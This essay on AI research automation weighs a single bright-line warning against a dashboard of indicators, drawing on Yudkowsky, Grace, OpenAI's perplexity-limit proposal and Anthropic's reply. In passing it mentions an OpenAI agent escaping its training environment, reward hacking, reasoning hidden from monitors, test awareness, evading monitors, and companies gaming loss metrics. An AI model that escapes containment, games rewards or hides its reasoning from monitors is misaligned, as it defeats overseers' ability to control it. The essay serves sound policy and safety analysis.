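# One clear line or many indicators: which kind of AI warning leads governments to act

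## Two ways to warn about AI that speeds up AI research

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, already hand most of their coding and a growing part of their research to their own models. If that continues, each improved model could help find the next improvement sooner, and AI could advance much faster. Governments and AI developers are therefore debating how to warn the public that this is happening. One side wants a single milestone that everyone can see AI pass, while the other wants a set of measurements that tracks the danger better but is hard to sum up in a headline.

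### How automation could outrun lawmaking

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: generating and selecting ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results. Automation can range from a researcher occasionally asking a model for a hypothesis to teams of AI systems carrying out every stage. Most real cases fall in between, which is the first difficulty for anyone who wants to announce that automation has arrived.

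The automation of AI research has advanced. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The same agents fail three quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running models for users. People still choose which problems to work on and which results to trust.

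A tool that makes researchers twice as fast gives a one-time gain. People worry more about a loop, which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and that workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. This could lead to what they call an "intelligence explosion", with years of progress squeezed into months or less. They list four things that counteract this loop: good ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may resist automation, and some steps take time (a training run can last three months or more).

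In their model, whether the loop outpaces the diminishing supply of ideas depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. This is the ratio of how much extra progress more research labor produces to how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1 and fades if *r* is below 1. Central estimates from past research in three AI subfields fall between 1.2 and 1.9.

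Software improvements now double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If AI did all the research, and neither computing power nor data ran short, each doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the one before, on the average of the estimates. The first would take 4.5 months, the second 3.4 and the third 2.6. Nine doublings would take about 17 months. By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks.

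This result depends on many assumptions. For two of the three subfields, the 90 percent range for *r* reaches below 1, where no lasting acceleration happens. But even the possibility of this result is a problem for a legislature. Seventeen months is less than the two-year term of a single US Congress, and legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up, as Chan and colleagues point out. If lawmakers waited to see the acceleration before drafting a bill, a year of progress would go by every five weeks while they held hearings. The paper therefore calls for advance preparations that governments would activate as evidence comes in.

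The evidence will probably still be incomplete when governments have to decide, partly because AI companies hold much of it. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Even people who saw the redacted material could interpret much of it in several ways. Another METR team, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure as they grow.

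### Four formats for a warning

So a warning has to go out early, on partial evidence, to people who mostly don't follow the field. The four terms below cover the forms it could take, each with an invented example.

A *bright line* is a single threshold, stated in advance, that AI either has crossed or has not. For example, the line could be crossed when an AI system, given one instruction and no further human help, trains a new model that scores higher than the original system on a fixed public exam.

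A *dashboard* is a set of separate indicators published side by side, with no rule for combining them into one verdict. For example, a government office might publish four figures each quarter: the share of research tasks that AI finishes unaided, the number of months between model generations, the share of AI-written code that a person reads, and the number of times an AI system got around its monitors. If AI is finishing more tasks and the generations are coming closer together, while human review holds steady and the incidents decline, readers have to decide for themselves whether that is alarming. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is a real dashboard, with separate entries for inputs such as agent usage, for the research process, and for outputs such as experiments run. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose a longer set of indicators,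 because no single metric tracks automation perfectly.

A *composite index* is one number computed from several indicators. The same imaginary office could put its four figures on a scale from 0 to 100, average them, and announce that the index stands at 61. The officials who choose the weights still judge what matters most, and most readers will never look at the weights. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a real example, though it measures AI models' general capabilities rather than research automation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99, with an uncertainty range from about 151.5 to 158.4. If someone had drawn a line at 155, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model was over it.

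A *trigger* is a threshold with a specific response decided in advance. For example, a rule might require every large developer to halt new training runs for ninety days once the index reaches 75, unless a regulator certifies its monitoring. In a 2025 comment on the US government's AI action plan, METR asked officials to prepare requirements of this kind, such as reporting training runs above a certain scale and tightening information security above a certain level of capability. METR left the thresholds unspecified, and setting them is the hard part.

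The difference between bright lines and triggers matters, though people often confuse the two. If no response is attached to a bright line, crossing it is only a news event. A trigger doesn't have to be a famous milestone, since a regulator could attach one to an index value or a single figure on a dashboard.

### Inform, mobilize, bind

A warning can serve three purposes. It can inform people by giving them a more accurate picture of what is happening. It can mobilize voters, journalists or legislators to demand something. It can also bind decision-makers by making it harder for them to do nothing when the time comes to act. Much of the argument over formats makes no progress because people have different purposes in mind.

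According to OpenAI's September data, its research organization runs 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agent time for every human workday. The figure counts running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to it as one that makes a discovery in that time. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that this sounds close to a claim that research there now goes three times faster. A campaigner could make effective use of the figure, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know how fast AI research is moving.

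A careful reader learns far more from OpenAI's November report than from any slogan, but a list of measurements doesn't commit anyone to a response. A number in a license condition could bind a company tightly even if almost no voters had heard of it, because only the regulator and the company's lawyers would need to understand it. The objection that the public will never follow a warning is therefore serious if the warning is meant to mobilize people, but fairly weak if it is meant only to bind.

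### Exact is not the same as legible

Two easily confused properties of a warning matter for these jobs. A warning is *exact* if two competent people with the same data would agree on whether AI has crossed the threshold. Its *legibility* is how easily people without training can tell what it means and why it matters. Exactness helps most with binding because it leaves less room to dispute that AI has crossed the threshold, while legibility helps most with mobilizing.

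The best current example is *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wants developers to compare models by this measure and base shared safety standards on it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate." The model sees the beginning of the sentence and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over the whole text.

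Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the correct tokens, "really," "like" and "chocolate." The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average is a loss of 0.77. A better model might assign 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8, for a lower loss of 0.65.

*Perplexity* expresses the same quantity on another scale, as *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.77 is a perplexity of about 2.15, which means the model's uncertainty about the next token is roughly equivalent to a choice among 2.15 equally likely options.

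According to OpenAI's figures, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Converted to perplexity, the range from GPT-3.5 to a loss of 0.70 is only 2.7 to 2.0, and 2.0 is equivalent to a coin toss between two tokens. A public warning could easily state that threshold, and people might even understand it, but they would have no idea why it should matter to them.

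Experts don't have a much firmer idea. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on this scale. The blog also points out that scores depend on the test text and on how a developer splits text into tokens. Until developers agree on a test, a 0.70 at one company need not match a 0.70 at another.

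Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss also does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

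The measure can still be useful. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) uses OpenAI's figures for its models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from the company's own code. Loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year, and from February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year. Few people outside the field could understand either rate. Anyone can understand "seven times faster", which comes from the same data, but they would still need someone to explain what is going faster and why it matters.

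The table sorts some of these warnings by the two properties.

| | Most voters can tell what it means and why it matters | Most voters cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Measurers would agree** | Nearest candidates: the share of a company's code that AI writes; the length of job that AI can finish alone | A pretraining loss of 0.70 on an agreed text |
| **Measurers could disagree** | "Superintelligence"; "an automated research intern" | Returns to research effort above 1 |

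People recognize the word "superintelligence," meaning AI far beyond human ability, from films and headlines, but no test settles when it has arrived. Returns to research effort, *r*, are precisely defined, but the plausible range for one subfield runs from 0.38 to 2.71. A threshold at 1 would be obscure, and it would be impossible to tell whether *r* had crossed it.

The "automated research intern" is a real AI milestone that comes close to the top left corner on legibility, since most people know roughly what an intern is. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached this goal, which it had set a year earlier. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how many of these tasks the system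 must be able to do or how reliably, and OpenAI did the measuring itself. A skeptic could point to the 46 percent success rate on tasks of a few hours and question whether the system counts as an intern. A supporter could reply that the definition doesn't require any particular success rate. Both would have a point, and a clear line is supposed to prevent this kind of dispute.

AI's share of new code is easier to count. But writing 80 percent of the code doesn't mean doing 80 percent of the research, and Anthropic passed that mark without an obvious moment when the public should have acted. The length of job that AI can finish alone may be the best candidate, and it is easy to understand. Anthropic reports that in about two years, Claude models went from finishing tasks that take people four minutes to finishing tasks that take them twelve hours. But the measured length depends on how often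 the model has to succeed, and a later Claude model was already near the limit of what METR could measure without writing new tasks.

That leaves the milestone most people would probably choose, an AI system that designs and builds its own successor with no human involved. It is alarming and easy to understand, and it could be made fairly exact if someone defined what counts as involvement, such as whether approving the budget does. But the 17-month calculation starts at full automation, so a government that took this as its first warning would begin preparing when it needed to have finished. Nothing AI has done so far is clearly both exact and easy to understand, and the best such milestone still to come may arrive too late.

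The two sides disagree about whether voters and legislators respond to one clear event or to accumulating evidence, and whether rival companies and governments can act together without a line they all know about. They also disagree about whether declaring a line in advance commits the officials who receive the warning to act when it is crossed, how each format lets those officials avoid blame, and whether mixed indicators make it easier for them to justify waiting.

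## The case for one public line

Supporters of a single public line base their argument on how people respond to unclear signs of danger, and seldom claim that the line would measure AI progress better than a dashboard. Most people hesitate to react alone because they might look foolish. Speaking up stops being embarrassing when something happens that everyone sees, and everyone knows that everyone saw it. A single line also lets reporters, voters and legislators all ask whether AI has crossed it and, if so, what the government is doing.

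### The smoke-filled room

Most of this argument goes back to Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which draws on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students were filling out a questionnaire when smoke began to fill the room. By Yudkowsky's account, students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time, but students sitting with two actors told to look unconcerned reacted only 10 percent of the time. When the experimenters put three real students together, nobody did anything in five of the eight groups, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough.

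If each of the three students in the real groups had been as ready to react as a student alone, the chance that none of them would react would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2 percent. Someone should have reacted in nearly every group, but someone did in only three out of eight. Eight groups is a small sample, but luck can't plausibly explain a gap that wide. Yudkowsky writes that he has read several replications and that the effect is large, though he cautions that any finding in psychology might still fail to hold up.

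His explanation is *pluralistic ignorance*, in which people hide their doubts and assume that others, who are doing the same, have none. Nobody wants to panic over something that turns out to be steam, so each student tries to look calm while checking the other two, and sees two people who look calm.

A fire alarm stops this, and Yudkowsky thinks most people misunderstand how. An alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, because so many alarms are false. If people left buildings because they had estimated the chance of a fire, smoke would move them more than an alarm does. The alarm creates common knowledge. Everybody hears it, knows that the others hear it, and knows that nobody will laugh at them for walking out.

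Three senators might each have read a worrying briefing about AI research automation. Each would sponsor a bill if the other two did, but none wants to look alarmist. Sending all three another briefing wouldn't change much, because none could tell how the other two had read it. But if they had agreed a year earlier on an event that would worry them, and that event now led the evening news, each would know that the other two were watching the same broadcast and remembered the agreement. This would be true even if the news taught them nothing new about the danger.

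The comparison is imperfect. The students had a few minutes to decide and would have lost almost nothing by leaving. Senators have staff, months of time and regular chances to ask each other what they think. Some will oppose a bill because they believe it would hurt the economy or help China, and an alarm doesn't address those objections. It can only help senators who are already worried and keeping quiet.

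A simpler argument for one line is that it gives everyone a shared question. On the imaginary dashboard described earlier, AI was finishing more research tasks while human review held steady and incidents declined. A reporter could lead with the tasks, a company could point to the review, and a senator who wanted to wait could cite the decline in incidents. All three would be accurate, but they would be addressing different questions. With one line, they might still disagree, but they would have to argue about the same question.

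Yudkowsky himself doesn't expect any such alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He expects plenty of warning signs, but thinks people will always be able to dispute them. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers learned something about AI, but also that chess was easier for a machine than many of them had thought. The first impressive feats tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated, so each looks less impressive once a machine has done it.

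Experts can't reliably settle the argument, because they are often wrong about their own work. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. Two eventually answered. One predicted that nobody would reach 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best results were then between 50 and 60 percent, and within months researchers had reached 70.

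Supporters of a public line can accept all this and still argue for one that governments declare in advance. Yudkowsky had in mind an event that would make it undeniable that AGI was close, whereas a declared line only requires people to have agreed to act when it is crossed. If governments had announced in 2015 that they would meet as soon as a computer beat a champion at the board game Go, they could have met in 2016 without first settling what the victory meant. They might also have met too early, or about the wrong thing, because whoever draws the line has to pick a milestone before anyone knows which milestones matter.

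### Do people need an alarm?

In *Beyond Fire Alarms*, Grace (2021) doubts that even fire alarms work the way Yudkowsky describes. Grace points to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a fire alarm also rang. The person alone still jumped up, and the people sitting with actors still stayed put. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and were very willing to leave when somebody in a vest told them to.

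A few staged videos don't show how often alarms fail, but regular failures would be a problem for the theory. Common knowledge requires people to be nearly certain about what others think. If everyone knows that people often ignore alarms, nobody who hears one can be sure that the others will find it normal to leave.

Grace also notes that Darley and Latané preferred a slightly different explanation of their results. They thought the students didn't see the smoke as dangerous because their companions looked relaxed. If legislators worried about AI are keeping quiet to avoid embarrassment, they need an event that makes it safe to speak. But if their colleagues' calm has stopped them worrying, they need better evidence, which a good dashboard might supply.

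Grace's larger objection is that people often act on risks without any alarm. In the 1970s, a few scientists worried about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Despite opposition from colleagues, they pressed their case until the field held a conference on the risks at Asilomar, California. Concern about the ozone layer also started with a few people. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported that the evidence strongly supported their hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer, and national bans on some uses of these chemicals followed. Even the bombing of Hiroshima, perhaps the nearest thing in history to a worldwide alarm, didn't produce immediate agreement on how to respond. Three days later Japan had not surrendered, and the United States bombed Nagasaki.

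Grace expects concern about AI to grow in the same way. Evidence builds up, a few people risk embarrassment by speaking up early, and the next few find it slightly easier. Fear of looking silly slows this process but doesn't stop it.

A supporter of a public line could agree and still object that the usual process is too slow. Chemists published the ozone hypothesis in 1974, and governments did not sign the treaty limiting the chemicals until 1987. Chan and colleagues calculated a runaway scenario in which efficiency doubles nine times in 17 months. Grace concedes that the usual process doesn't look obviously up to the challenge.

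Supporters can also cite another of Grace's observations, that people have to build fire alarms. Somebody installed the bell in a dormitory, and somebody decided that students must leave when it rings. A student who walks out is only obeying a rule, so nobody can tell whether the student is frightened. The official who wrote the rule doesn't look frightened either, because writing an evacuation policy before any fire is an ordinary part of the job. People can even set such a rule for themselves, by saying they aren't too worried about the smoke but will go outside if the alarm rings.

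All of this works because someone chose the response in advance, so it supports a trigger more than a bright line with no response attached. A government that only promises to take a milestone seriously hasn't decided what to do when it is reached. A reader's comment on *Beyond fire alarms* turns Grace's argument around in a similar way. The reader argues that alarms may well be rare in nature, but that this is bad news, because creating common knowledge takes effort and we shouldn't expect to find it where no one has made that effort.

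### A line that rivals can agree on

Rival companies and governments can't order each other to act the way an authority can order everyone out of a building, so they would need a line that each could expect the others to accept. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this kind of problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City on a certain day if the two had not agreed on a place or time and could not communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. The only special merit of either choice was that each person could expect the other to think of it too.

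Schelling called such a choice a *focal point*, and he thought that enemies could find one as well. Two armies can keep to a limit of "no gas" without ever discussing it. A limit of "some gas" would raise the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances, and each side would have its own answers. (Economists have since tested in the laboratory whether a known threshold helps groups cooperate.)

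The best-known red lines for AI follow the "no gas" pattern. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, issued a statement after an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing. One of its red lines is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This includes building a new system of similar or greater ability.

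Most people would understand that line at once, and negotiators from rival countries could each arrive at it. It would be harder to tell whether AI had crossed it. The wording covers what a system is *able* to do, so a company could cross the line without letting its system try, and only testing would reveal it. Approval and help also come in degrees, and a company whose staff only signed off on the budget could still claim to have respected the line.

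Campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent supporters. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are workable in practice and strongly enforced. It suggests examples, such as a ban on AI systems that replicate themselves, but leaves the choice of lines to governments. With less than four weeks left, they have reached no such agreement. The deadline is itself a clear line, since nobody can dispute whether it has passed. But the Call is a petition and can't impose any consequence on governments that miss it.

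### A limit measured in loss

Pachocki's proposal of November 22, 2026 would define the line by pretraining loss. OpenAI's newest models already score below 0.8, and he expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. Manheim (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* as writing that he doesn't know what those capabilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them today. He also expects that, in that range, the main methods of checking a model's behavior will get worse and models will become more aware of being tested.

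He therefore wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would commit to halt at the first limit until they had reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki concedes. Different companies' scores are hard to compare. Nobody can tell from a score which dangerous abilities to test for. The score also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Finally, some of any text is unpredictable, so loss has to stop falling somewhere above zero, and nobody knows where.

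Manheim explains that the scores are hard to compare because Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies have equally good models, and the negative logarithms for a certain passage add up to 91 for each. If the first company splits the passage into 100 tokens, its loss is 0.91, which is GPT-4's score. If the second splits it into 130 tokens, its loss is 0.70, and it appears to have reached Pachocki's window even though its model is no better.

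Both companies could easily correct for this by dividing by the number of characters. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that adjusting the figures wasn't hard and that they weren't making a specific proposal. Manheim accepts that the words "other measurements" allow for this, but objects that a company seeking a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule is unfair to them. This is a serious complaint about a focal point. Grand Central worked because it didn't favor either person, whereas OpenAI measured its scores on its own code.

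A number also raises the questions that "some gas" does, such as why the line should be 0.70 when 0.69 would do as well. One value in the window stands out, a loss of about 0.693, which corresponds to a perplexity of exactly 2, or a coin toss between two tokens. Negotiators might well settle on it because 2 is a round number, but it has no known connection to danger.

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, still think a simple version of the idea would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing AI down. In this version, developers would train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. One advantage is the concrete metric. Companies that only promise to write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a model is safe, have a lot of freedom in what they write, but they have less freedom with a score.

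Companies could still cheat, and Larsen and colleagues give an absurd example. A company could train a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would assign a probability of zero to every token containing one, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test text would give it infinite loss. It would get the worst possible score on the official measure but remain extremely capable at anything that doesn't need a Z. That trick would be obvious, but subtler versions probably exist. Catching them would take auditors who could read a company's training methods and data, and Pachocki doesn't say who would judge whether companies are complying.

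A worse problem is that AI could become dangerous even if companies respected the limit, because they could keep improving their models after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for this to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build even smarter systems. OpenAI's history makes this easier to believe. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came almost three years apart and differed little in loss, so a public that watched only loss would have missed most of what happened in between.

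Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the gap using reasoning models that anyone can download. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52 percent as fast among models with the same perplexity as among the best downloadable models overall (range 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds at the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

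Companies could also keep discovering better training methods and save them for later. If a company then broke the agreement, or a rival stole the methods, AI could quickly get most of the way to where it would have been without the limit. Larsen and colleagues would prefer a limit that also covered such discoveries. They still support the simpler one because it would gain some time, and because developers could amend a flawed standard once it existed. Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, was more doubtful about basing a limit on loss.

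### What is left if nobody draws the line

Pachocki gave a window, but as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, he didn't say where the first limit should sit or when it should take effect. Eight days later, in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but a developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They recommended perplexity as the measure, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ", and wrote that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

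*People must remain in control of the future* named no number. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the essay also didn't specify who would check on companies or what would happen to one that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the essay, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

According to Constantin, OpenAI says that in September it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a while because an agent had broken out of its closed training environment, and that this put it at a real disadvantage against competitors. But the company stopped because of an accident, and outsiders still can't tell what score would make it stop again.

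Some of the social argument for a public line still holds even if the line has no number. Grace suggests that news of Stephen Hawking calling AI a problem is more like a fire alarm than any technical advance is, because a respected person has taken responsibility for the judgment. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. A legislator who says the same thing now has less reason to worry about sounding eccentric.

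The rest of the argument depends on an actual line. Without one, there is no crossing for the evening news to lead with. Reporters can ask where the limit should be, but every company can give a different answer. Altman and Brockman also risk little embarrassment if they back down later, because they haven't stated a number.

An alarm whose limits have yet to be set might even do harm, because it gives people another reason to wait. Yudkowsky complained in 2017 that people were putting off work on AI safety until some unspecified future event.

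Developers may not have long to choose a number while they are still far from it, as Grace's writer of evacuation rules is far from the fire. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, loss would fall from 0.76, where OpenAI's models started producing groundbreaking mathematics, to 0.70 in less than five months. At the older rate, it would take almost three years. The faster rate could be misleading. OpenAI used little test text, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. If the faster rate is real, loss would cross the whole window from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks, and negotiators could easily spend longer than that arguing over which end to choose.

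## The case for many measures

People who favor a dashboard think those negotiators would be arguing over the wrong question, because whichever end of the window they chose, they would be tracking only one property of a technology that could become dangerous in several ways. Chan and colleagues argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that metrics are most useful in combination, because each makes up for weaknesses in the others. Suppose a company starts leaving more of its high-stakes decisions to AI. That might only mean that AI has become good at making them. But if the company's reviewers are also finding more defects in AI's work, the combination looks more like recklessness, which neither figure would show alone.

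A badly chosen line can also do harm. If AI becomes dangerous without crossing it, everyone watching the line has a reason to feel safe. If AI crosses it and nothing bad happens, fewer people will listen to the next warning from those who drew it.

AI has already passed milestones that could have embarrassed a government that had chosen them as its warning line. In their paper on the intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. In 2020 that would have seemed a sensible place to draw the line. AI has now crossed it without any harm visible to voters, and a government that had called an emergency session over it would have trouble calling another.

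### Twenty-five researchers on red lines

The most direct evidence of what AI researchers think about this comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Eleven of the researchers were current or former employees of leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

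The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response by developers or governments if AI crosses it. The researchers were split on whether such limits were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems with them.

One problem with a red line is what Field and colleagues call the specification problem. A forecasting researcher said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. People fear AI that improves itself without human help, but that ability is hard to measure. A score of 90 percent on a programming test is easy to measure, but an AI system could reach it without being able to improve itself, or learn to improve itself while still failing the test.

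Timing is another problem. One researcher said that a line could hold back useful work if set too early and be no help when needed if set too late. Another expected that AI might reach any threshold chosen now and turn out to be "not that big of a deal," making the choice look silly in hindsight. A third predicted that verifying companies' compliance would be "a nightmare."

The interviews also show how hard it would be to choose the line. When Field and colleagues asked what evidence would change people's minds, coding ability came up in eight conversations, often as the length of job AI can finish alone. Demonstrations, such as a model that trains another model by itself, came up in five. One researcher would watch for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive, and another for the moment when people can no longer understand how a model works. Each would be a reasonable line, but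 AI could cross them years apart.

Five of the 25 researchers clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, and several of them brought it up without being asked. One wanted mandatory reporting and monitoring so that people could make informed decisions as AI developed. Almost all of the 25 liked some form of transparency, but many may also have wanted red lines, so five is the better count of those who would choose many indicators over one red line.

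A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy." A fixed rule treats a dangerous model the same as a harmless one with the same score. But people don't have to trust the judgment of whoever applies the rule, as they would with a dashboard, which someone has to interpret. That person may work for the company or answer to a minister who would rather not act.

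These interviews are better evidence of which arguments exist than of how many researchers accept them. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. Ten of the 25 were found through personal contacts and recommendations, and most of the others through papers and workshops on related subjects, so the sample leans toward people already interested in the topic. One person sorted the answers into themes, and an AI model classified the interviewees' positions for the charts. The interviews also took place before most of the automation that companies reported in 2026. AI researchers should know whether a threshold can capture a risk, but they have no special knowledge of what makes a legislature act.

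### Kaplan's objections to a loss limit

Kaplan of Anthropic replied to OpenAI's proposed threshold on December 4, 2026. He agrees with Pachocki that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, and he calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool, but he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. 机器之心's detailed Chinese account, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), includes his figures.

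His first objection is that loss doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is one example, and two more OpenAI models show this more clearly. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
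| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed in 2024 never to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have had to stop GPT-4.5 but could have gone ahead with o3, the more capable of the two. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. A limit on loss works only if loss gives an upper bound on what a model can do, but Kaplan thinks it tends to give only a lower bound (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

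Kaplan's data are kinder to loss than this argument suggests. Anthropic disclosed both figures for seven models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased. Ranking the seven by loss gives almost the same order as ranking them by capability, with only two neighbors swapped. The best of them, an internal model from November, had the lowest loss (0.225) and the highest score (186.3). So loss can track capability well when one company is improving pretraining and reinforcement learning together. (Anthropic's losses are far below OpenAI's only because each company uses its own test text and units.)

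But a limit on loss would give companies a reason to stop improving pretraining and reinforcement learning together. Kaplan expects they would focus on reinforcement learning, starting from smaller and cheaper pretrained models, and thinks this would be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic rewards. If one of them mistakenly rewards the wrong behavior, the model can learn to get the reward instead of doing what people want.

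He supports this with automated safety audits of four Claude models that went through the same later training. The models built on larger and stronger pretraining behaved better. Misbehavior scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may partly explain its low score. And results from four models at one company don't show what would happen at a company that had used much more reinforcement learning to get around a limit.

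OpenAI worries about the opposite danger, that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. Kaplan accepts that this is happening, but replies that better pretraining also improves the models that do the monitoring, and that capping pretraining alone would be riskier on balance. Neither company has published evidence that would settle the question.

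His remaining objection is that a company could make its loss look worse while giving up almost no revenue, since customers don't pay for low loss. To look worse on a broad capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures. He wants developers to track how capable models are after training, whether they can evade the systems that monitor them, how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how much people are still involved in that research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures on models that nobody outside has seen. Lorica has a similar list for 2027, topped by how much of the work on new models AI does and progress in monitoring those models.

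One of the measures Kaplan adds, the Epoch Capabilities Index, is a composite index, so he accepts some summary measures. He objects to loss because it summarizes only one stage of training.

### What the dashboard would contain

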